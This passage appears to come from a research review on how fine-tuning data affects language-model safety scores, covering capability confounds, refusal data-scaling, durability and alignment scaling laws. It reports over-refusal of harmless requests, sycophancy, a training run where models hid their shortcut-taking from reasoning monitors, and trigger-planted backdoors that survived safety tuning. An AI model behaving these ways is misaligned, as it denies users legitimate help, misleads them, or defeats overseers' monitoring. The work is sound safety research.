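Results from different safety tests also often disagree. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), tests labelled with the same capability usually rank models alike, while tests that share a label such as "refusal" or "bias" often have correlations near or below zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared several tests that had no strong positive correlation with capability in Ren and colleagues' data, including MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test. Many had very low correlations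 with one another, but results from the three jailbreak tests clearly agreed. Researchers therefore need to measure each test's correlation with capability separately, preferably on models like the one being tuned.

### Subtracting the expected gain

Ren and colleagues compare finished models, but a similar calculation can be made for a data-scaling curve. Suppose that between 1,000 and 100,000 examples a model's safety score rises by 20 points and its capability score by 10. Across other models, each extra point of capability goes with 1.5 points of safety. The capability gain alone would then predict a rise of 15 points, and the part left over is

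20 − 1.5 × 10 = 5 points.

The extra data's estimated alignment gain is 5 points, a quarter of what the safety curve alone would suggest. This estimate depends on several assumptions, and it could be too high or too low if they fail.

- *The slope is the effect of capability.* If capable models also get more alignment training, some of the 1.5 points come from that training. If capability itself contributes only 0.5 points, the expected gain is 5 and the remainder is 15.
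- *The slope for other models applies to this one.* Models differ mainly in their pretraining, whereas the points on this curve differ in tuning. In Ren and colleagues' data, TruthfulQA scores rose 24% more steeply with capability among chat models than among base models. A slope 24% steeper than 1.5 would leave only 1.4 points.
- *The capability score measures general ability.* If the tuning data resemble the capability tests, the model may gain 10 points on those tests without becoming much more able at anything else. The calculation would then subtract too much.
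- *The relationship is a straight line.* A safety score near its ceiling will rise by less than the slope predicts, which could make the remainder negative even if the model's behaviour had improved.

Sampling error also makes the remainder uncertain. If the standard errors are 2 points for the safety gain, 1 point for the capability gain and 0.3 for the slope, the remainder has a standard error of about 3.9 points and a 95% interval from −3 to 13. The calculation can show that most of a rise might be competence, but it will rarely establish that a small remainder is alignment.

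The part of a safety-score gain that capability doesn't explain includes the effects of anything else that raises the score, as well as better alignment. For example, a model that learns to refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones could gain many points without becoming more capable.

One way to check that a remainder is more than noise is to compare it with the remainder from another test. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 across models, after adjusting for capability, between resistance to jailbreaks and safety on AgentHarm, which gives models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so this is good evidence of a shared tendency to comply or refuse, but not of good behaviour in general. The adjusted scores on two other agent-safety tests had no clear relationship with jailbreak resistance.

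### When a loss of ability looks like harm

The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on ordinary tasks and then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. One of the tasks, ARC, required the models to answer school science questions with a single letter.

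The tuned models got better at science, but some also began to answer harmful prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked many of these replies as unsafe. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on ARC rose from 86% to 91% while the share of replies marked unsafe rose from 7% to 36%. For a 4-billion-parameter version, the unsafe share rose from 27% to 49%. The two Llama models changed by less than 2 points.

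An answer of just "C" doesn't help someone plan a crime, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the classifier misclassified a lack of capability as a lack of safety. Some of its classifications may still have been correct, because another task required true-or-false answers, and "True" alone can be a harmful reply to a bigoted question.

Subtracting a capability gain would make this error worse. The models' accuracy on the tuned task went up, so the adjustment would raise the expected safety score and make the apparent loss of alignment even larger. The models had lost the ability to write a relevant reply, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of the replies alongside safety scores, since unusually high perplexity is a sign of incoherent text. They also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the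 tuning task.

Other conclusions also depended on the choice of benchmark and evaluator. After tuning on grade-school maths, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave fewer harmful replies on one set of prompts and more on another. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on general instructions, the share of replies that Llama Guard rated harmful fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while compliance measured by a second evaluator rose. Both results could be correct, because a model can answer a risky question without giving dangerous details. These experiments varied the number of passes rather than the number of examples, but the direction of a data-scaling curve could also depend on the benchmark or evaluator.

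On other tests, a model can score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a failed attempt looks the same as a refusal. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three agent-safety tests, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-worst GPQA score. It may have refused the tasks, or tried and failed. If it tried and failed, tuning that made it more competent would make its safety curve fall.

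### Alignment that depends on competence

The main objection to subtracting capability is that some alignment is partly competence. A model that doesn't recognise the symptoms of a stroke won't know to tell a user to call an ambulance, however consistently it puts users' safety first. If tuning teaches it the symptoms, its advice becomes safer because it knows more. In the earlier example, some of the 15 points subtracted as capability could be improvements of this kind, which would benefit users.

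Ren and colleagues would reply that safety properties that improve with capability will probably improve anyway as models grow, so safety research should concentrate on problems that persist. That is a good reason to direct research elsewhere, but the improvements could still be gains in alignment.

More capable models don't reliably behave better. Ren and colleagues note that people argue without evidence both that smarter AI systems will be more moral and, in reply, that sociopaths can understand morality without acting on it. In their sycophancy results, the more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, which counts against the first claim as a general rule.

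Whether to subtract capability gains depends on what the curve is for. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know the full 20-point gain, as long as the test measures something that matters to users. Someone asking whether tuning changed the model's tendencies needs to remove the effect of capability, but subtraction is crude because it treats every gain that correlates with capability as irrelevant.

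### Matched checkpoints and tests of choice

A better comparison holds capability fixed. Data-scaling curves keep the base model the same, which removes the large pretraining differences that drive Ren and colleagues' correlations. But tuning also changes capability, so researchers still need to control for it.

Researchers could tune one copy of a base model on conversations that show good conduct and another on maths and reading exercises, saving checkpoints along the way, then compare a checkpoint from each copy with the same capability score. If both had gained 10 points of capability, but safety had risen by 20 points in the first and 12 in the second, the 8-point difference could not come from a difference in overall capability. This comparison doesn't require an estimate from other models of how much safety rises with capability. However, the same average score can reflect different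 skills. The first model may have become better at understanding people while the second became better at algebra. The checkpoints should therefore also match on whatever skill the safety test requires, such as explaining what a disguised request is really for.

The most direct remedy is to test which option a model chooses when it is capable of both. In one of Petrova and Burden's scenarios, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator and pushes the model to withdraw an accurate criticism. If the model has already identified the flaw and then drops the criticism, ignorance can't explain the change.

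An invented example shows how such a test changes a curve. Researchers ask a model each of 1,000 factual questions twice, first neutrally and then with a user insisting on a wrong answer.

| Examples | Correct when asked neutrally | Still correct under pressure | Raw score | Score on questions it knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 600 | 480 | 48% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 640 | 64% | 80% |

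The raw score rises by 16 points because the model can answer 200 more questions correctly. When challenged, it still abandons one in five of its correct answers. That rate might be higher or lower for the new answers than for the old ones, so researchers should also compare the two versions on the questions that both answer correctly before being challenged.

Tests of choice have weaknesses of their own. A model may behave differently in a fictional scenario than with a real user, and on long tasks it can be hard to establish that the model could have taken the better course. These tests also can't rank models that all get a perfect score. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every harmful request. No model had a perfect score once the results were averaged over three different jailbreak prompts.

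## How much data installs safety behaviour and how much removes it

Some data-scaling curves measure behaviour more directly, by how often a model helps with harmful requests. On blunt requests, these curves flatten within a few hundred training examples. The same studies show that a model can keep changing after the curve flattens, for better or worse, and that the plateau doesn't show how long the behaviour will last. The early plateau is therefore weaker evidence that alignment is shallow than it first appears.

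### Thirteen examples among a thousand

Zhou and colleagues included 13 prompts with some toxicity or malice in their 1,000 training examples. They wrote responses that rejected all or part of each request and explained why. The tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 potentially sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, for example, but was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit.

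Because only ten prompts were tested, a result of six out of ten means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues also didn't report a version trained without the 13 examples, so we can't tell how much of the safe behaviour came from those examples. The rest of the training set mostly showed a helpful, well-mannered assistant, which might have been enough to select a character who declines to help with crimes.

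Later experiments make that explanation less likely, because models tuned only on general instructions often comply with harmful requests.

### The first few hundred safety examples

Much of this later work builds on *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, in which Bianchi and colleagues (2023) added safe responses to ordinary SFT data. They made 2,483 examples by rewriting harmful prompts from an Anthropic collection as instructions and having a language model write the responses. Adding a small number of these examples made models safer, but adding more made them refuse more harmless requests.

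Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) plotted a more detailed curve from the same dataset in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus up to 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples. One automatic grader scored harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another counted unsafe responses to prompts designed to get around refusals.

| Safety examples added | Harmfulness score | Unsafe responses |
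| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 51% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 39% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7% |

The first 250 examples cut unsafe responses by about 44 percentage points, and the next 750 cut them by only 7. Some slowing is inevitable as a percentage approaches zero, but the curve also flattens in log-odds. The log-odds of an unsafe response fell by 0.57 between 250 and 500 examples, and by only 0.22 between 500 and 1,000. So the model learned less from the second doubling than from the first, at least with this dataset.

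Choosing the examples carefully helped most when there were few of them. Pham and colleagues sampled evenly across categories of harm and kept only refusals of harmful requests. This reduced unsafe responses from 27% to 20% with 150 examples, but with 1,000 the difference was less than one percentage point.

The saturation point also depends on the kind of harm. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) applied Bianchi and colleagues' method with between 100 and 1,000 safe responses. Across 518 harmful prompts from four benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave 80 harmful responses after training on 100 examples and 14 after training on 1,000. Nearly all the improvement came from one benchmark, on hateful speech, where harmful responses fell from 70 to 10. On the other three combined, they fell from 10 to 4,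 so 100 examples would have seemed nearly enough on those benchmarks alone.

Changing the training method had an even larger effect. Lu and colleagues' own method trains on harmful responses and pushes the model's predictions away from them and from words with similar meanings. With 100 such examples, the same model gave 5 harmful responses instead of 80. The number of examples needed for safe behaviour therefore depends on the training method as well as the base model.

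Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, extended the range to 2,048 safety examples and tested four base models. With 256 examples, every model complied with at most 6% of the requests in two sets of direct harmful prompts, so a few hundred examples are enough for direct requests, and more data can help very little. Disguised requests remain a problem. On four benchmarks with jailbreak-style prompts, Llama 3.1 8B still complied with 20% to 25% on average, depending on the form of its training responses.

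### When more safety data makes a model worse

A model could get a perfect score on all these tests by refusing everything, so researchers also measure false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

Kim and Kim split each safety response into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They tuned separate models on the statements alone, the rationales alone or both. The table shows the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that two of their models refused.

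| Model and training responses | 256 examples | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, statements | 54% | 68% | 75% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 60% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rationales | 35% | 29% | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, statements | 58% | 63% | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, both | 53% | 56% | 58% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rationales | 29% | 30% | 42% | 44% |

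False refusals were more common with 2,048 examples than with 256 in 11 of the 12 combinations of four models and three kinds of response. Pham and colleagues saw a similar rise. The later examples made the models less useful, but they would seem to do nothing on a graph of harmful compliance alone.

The percentages overstate outright refusals, because Kim and Kim's judge counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer or ethical caution, even if it then gave the information. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than the individual percentages.

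Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 7% and 4% of the requests in the two harmful sets, no better than the models tuned on 256 examples. But it refused only 17% of the harmless look-alikes, which shows how much those models still had to learn about recognising harmless requests.

### A value or a template

Kim and Kim's comparisons suggest that models tuned on standard refusals rely heavily on alarming words when refusing requests. We might expect this if the early plateau meant that a model had learned a template for refusing rather than learned to avoid causing harm, which should make its refusals depend on what a request means.

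With 256 training examples, removing the refusal statements and keeping the rationales cut Llama's false refusals from 60% to 35%. Its compliance stayed at 2% on one set of harmful requests and rose from 2% to 6% on the other. False refusals were 25% for rationales that included the specific danger, compared with 37% for rationales that referred vaguely to "this request".

Using the same statement every time mattered more than its wording. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, false refusals rose from 35% to 55%, although the phrase is not a refusal. Replacing the usual apologies with 15 different refusal statements gave a false refusal rate of 45%. The likely reason is that a fixed opening is easy to predict from a few suspicious words, so the model learns that shortcut before anything subtler.

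They also examined which words in 79 harmless prompts most affected how Llama began its response. For the model tuned on full responses, the most influential words sounded risky in 61% of cases and carried little meaning in another 30%. For the model tuned on rationales, they were relevant to the request in 99% of cases.

In a further experiment, Kim and Kim added refusal statements only to training responses whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. The share for harmless "money" prompts also fell, from 60% to 42%, even though they had added no refusal statements to the training responses for "money" prompts. Each word had 50 test prompts, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

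Lu and colleagues concluded that refusals in the training data don't cause false refusals, which seems to contradict Kim and Kim's conclusion. Their method uses no refusals in training, yet false refusals rose as the models became safer, along the same curve as for models trained on refusals. Kim and Kim's comparison is good evidence that refusal statements increase false refusals, because it changes only the form of the response. But their models trained on 256 examples with rationales still refused between 24% and 35% of harmless prompts, so refusal statements can't be the only cause. Both results would make sense if any safety data teaches a model to associate certain words with danger and a fixed opening strengthens the association.

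Kim and Kim's most informative test for the thin-layer debate involved no training. They gave the base Llama model a prompt with general instructions and five sample exchanges, three of which answered a harmful request with a rationale. The model complied with 6% of the requests in each harmful set and refused 17% of the harmless look-alikes, about the same as Meta's post-trained model. The base model could therefore already distinguish the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Tuning on 256 examples taught models to use that distinction when refusing, but rather crudely, and they did worse on harmless prompts than the prompted base model.

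For blunt requests, safety tuning seems to add little information or new ability. The early plateau is better evidence that the model has learned when to refuse than that it has acquired a general concern about harm.

### Durability as a second curve

The curves so far show how much data it takes to install a behaviour. To measure how durable the behaviour is, researchers train the finished model further on other data and plot how much of the behaviour remains. They can then repeat the test on models with different amounts of safety training.

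Suppose one model is trained on 250 safety examples and another on 10,000, and both refuse 95% of harmful requests. After identical further training, the first refuses 40% and the second 85%. The extra examples made the behaviour more durable, even though the data-scaling curve was flat before the further training. If both had fallen to 40%, the extra examples would have improved neither the refusal rate before further training nor the rate after it.

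Several studies find that small amounts of later training can weaken refusals, even when the data is unrelated to safety. Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether more alignment data would slow it.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* bases its explanation on compression, treating training on a dataset as learning to store it in fewer bits. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model has limited capacity, so fitting one dataset better can mean fitting another worse.
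2. Pretraining data is vastly larger than alignment data, so a small loss of fit per token costs far more bits in total on the pretraining data.
3. When new training disturbs the model, it therefore gives up its fit to the alignment data first.
4. Its behaviour moves back towards what it learned in pretraining.

In the theory, a model's fit to a dataset deteriorates at a rate inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment used a million, the fit to the alignment data would deteriorate about a million times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ten times as much alignment data would cut that ratio to about 100,000, but no realistic amount would bring the two rates close to equal.

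The theory also predicts a stronger pull back on heavily aligned models, which could cancel part of that benefit. A weakness of the argument is that later tuning usually trains only on the new data, so the loss does not directly reward the model for preserving its fit to the pretraining text. The argument still needs to show how the comparison of total bits relates to what training does.

### Rebound and relearning

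Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, try to supply that link by working out how each training step changes the probability of an aligned response. Call that probability s. In the simplest version of their theory, a small SFT step changes s in proportion to

s(1 − s) × (rebound + drive), where

rebound = −s Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ bᵢ² and

drive = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)dᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the probability that the next token is i when the response turns out to be aligned, bᵢ is the same probability when it doesn't, and dᵢ is the probability in the training data. The drive is positive when the data resembles the model's aligned responses more than its unaligned ones. The rebound usually opposes the dominant behaviour, and grows as that behaviour becomes more uniform.

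Suppose s is 0.9, every aligned response starts with the same token, and unaligned ones start with any of ten tokens equally often. The rebound on that first token is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If aligned responses also had ten equally likely openings, the rebound would be −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, about 11 times weaker. This suggests that refusals with a fixed opening may be less durable as well as less discriminating. Kim and Kim didn't test their models' durability, but the fixed opening made the first token far more predictable. On harmful prompts, the first token's entropy (zero when the token is certain) was 0.04 for Llama tuned on full responses and 1.11 for Llama tuned on rationales.

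To test their predictions, Huang and colleagues tuned base models on general instructions, gave them different amounts of safety training, and then trained them in the opposite direction. Safety quickly fell back to about its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Misaligned models likewise returned to normal after a few steps on benign data.

Huang and colleagues compared four safety datasets, ranging from a single response template to many response styles. Models trained on the more varied data reached higher safety scores, and those scores fell more slowly during later training, even when that training had nothing to do with safety. The results suggest that repeating similar refusals is a poor way to make alignment last. They don't rule out a benefit from many more distinct examples, because the experiments varied the number of training steps and the diversity of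 the responses.

Longer safety training also had an effect that the safety score did not measure. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, reversed the training until their scores were close to the original level, and then repeated the safety training. Models with more safety training in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster. The same happened when the trained behaviour was emergent misalignment, so a model that seems repaired may relapse quickly.

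A result from Pham and colleagues fits this pattern. After the same tuning with 100 random safety examples, Llama 3 had a harmfulness score of 1.80, while its instruction-tuned version scored 0.83. The instruction-tuned model may have relearned safe behaviour faster or kept more of it throughout.

These findings complicate the idea of durability, since a behaviour can be both easy to suppress and easy to restore. The theory assumes that the way training on one example affects others stays fairly stable, which may not hold in large-scale post-training. Huang and colleagues tested only SFT with limited data, and inferred the two forces from the models' behaviour because they couldn't measure them directly.

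### Safety data in pretraining

If later training undoes alignment because alignment uses so little data, one remedy is to put safety data into pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* inserts short safety judgments throughout the pretraining text. It divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labels each segment as safe or as a particular kind of unsafe content. The model learns to produce these labels as it writes and to stop after an unsafe one. Post-training continues this practice.

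The main experiment pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that text contained at least 750 million judgments. By comparison, a few hundred refusals are enough to deal with blunt requests.

A model that learned to make these judgments only in post-training recognised 80% of unsafe responses. A model that also learned them in pretraining recognised 91%, although slightly more of its warnings were false. Both kept their safe behaviour after ordinary further tuning. Under tuning designed to remove that behaviour, the first model quickly stopped making the judgments, while the second was more resistant.

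That supports the claim that pretraining can make safety behaviour more durable, but the more durable model both learned the judgments earlier and saw many more of them. A model that saw an equally large and varied set after pretraining might be as durable, in which case quantity would matter more than timing.

The durability also depended on the developer keeping some control. In the main tests, the developer mixed about 30 of its own examples into any later training data and prompted the model to begin each response with a safety judgment. With both precautions, the model complied with harmful requests 0% of the time after ordinary further tuning and 7% after hostile tuning, compared with about 21% and 80% without them. Someone who publishes a model's weights can't enforce either precaution, so the method doesn't solve the problem for open models.

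Removing harmful text from pretraining may not be enough either. *Beyond Safe Data* tested this by teaching models the health effects of invented compounds, where the only forbidden questions asked how to cause a harmful effect. A small model that had never seen text answering such questions still answered 43% of them after ordinary further tuning, presumably because it could reverse the facts it had learned about side effects. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated these answers, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. Removing only the text that answered forbidden questions, and adding safety judgments, kept accuracy at 75% and reduced harmful answers to 2%.

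### Better scores with the behaviour still there

More training can also improve a safety score by making bad behaviour harder to see. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This would look like rapid progress on a curve based on reading the model's reasoning. Google uses the case to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

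A hidden behaviour can also survive safety training that doesn't include the prompts that trigger it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, planted such a behaviour in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, so that each gave a fixed hostile reply whenever its prompt contained a trigger. Training on 128 to 256 safety examples that included the trigger removed the behaviour. When the examples left out the trigger, the behaviour survived at four of the five sizes, and a test without the trigger would have missed it.

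The amount of data needed to remove a hidden behaviour depends on whether the examples elicit it. A few hundred examples that do may be enough where a much larger set of ordinary ones has no effect. Behaviours planted with a trigger may be easier to remove than those that develop naturally, because in the natural case nobody knows in advance which examples to include.

### A separate curve for each risk

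Because results vary so much between behaviours, Canale proposes measuring the effort of alignment separately for each risk. The effort for a risk r is the amount of a stated resource, such as examples or compute, that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. The proposed law is

B_r(N) = a_r N^(α_r),

where N is a measure of capability such as the number of parameters, a_r sets the scale and α_r shows how fast the effort grows. If a developer's alignment budget grows in proportion to N, an exponent below 1 means that this risk takes up a shrinking share of it. An exponent above 1 means a growing share.

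This law relates effort to model size, while a data-scaling curve keeps the base model fixed. For each model size, researchers can draw a data-scaling curve and find the smallest number of examples that meets the target. Each of these numbers gives one point on the curve of effort against size.

Canale's targets would also limit false refusals and lost capability, so that refusing everything doesn't count as success. Suppose the target for Llama 3.1 8B in Kim and Kim's experiments is to comply with at most 5% of the requests in each harmful set and refuse at most 30% of harmless look-alikes. No tested number of bare refusal statements meets this target, and adding more makes the model worse. With rationales, only the 512-example model meets it, because the 256-example model misses both limits and the larger sets bring false refusals back above 30%. The margins are small enough to be partly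 chance, but the number of examples needed for safety clearly can't be determined without also setting a limit on false refusals.

Canale measured the compute needed to correct three other behaviours in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All three tests used questions with two possible answers.

| Risk | Target | Exponent | Effort for a model ten times as large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
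| False answers | at most 10% | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as power-seeking | at most 5% | 0.48 | 3 times |
| Sycophancy | agreement with the user's view at most 55% | 0.89 | 8 times |

The sycophancy estimate is too uncertain to show whether the exponent is below 1. The results cover one training method and one main family of models, and choosing between two answers is a limited test of what a model will do. Still, larger models in that family needed slightly less compute to correct false answers, while correcting risky dispositions took about three times as much compute for every tenfold increase in model size.

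Whether larger models need less training to become robust can depend on whether training is measured in examples or compute. Canale also reanalysed published data on training text classifiers to resist attacks. Larger classifiers needed fewer examples, with an exponent of −0.42, but more compute, with an exponent of 0.60. A classifier ten times as large would need about 0.4 times as many examples and four times as much compute.

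Adding together the effort spent on every risk can hide the risk that will matter most. Suppose one risk takes 90 units of effort in a small model and grows with model size with an exponent of 0.5, while another takes 10 units and has an exponent of 1.2. The total is 100. In a model 100 times as large, the first takes 900 units and the second about 2,500. A power law fitted to the two totals has an exponent of about 0.77, which suggests that alignment is taking up a shrinking share of the budget. For a model another 100 times as large, that law predicts a total of about 116,000 units. The true total would be about 640,000, nearly all of it spent on the second risk.
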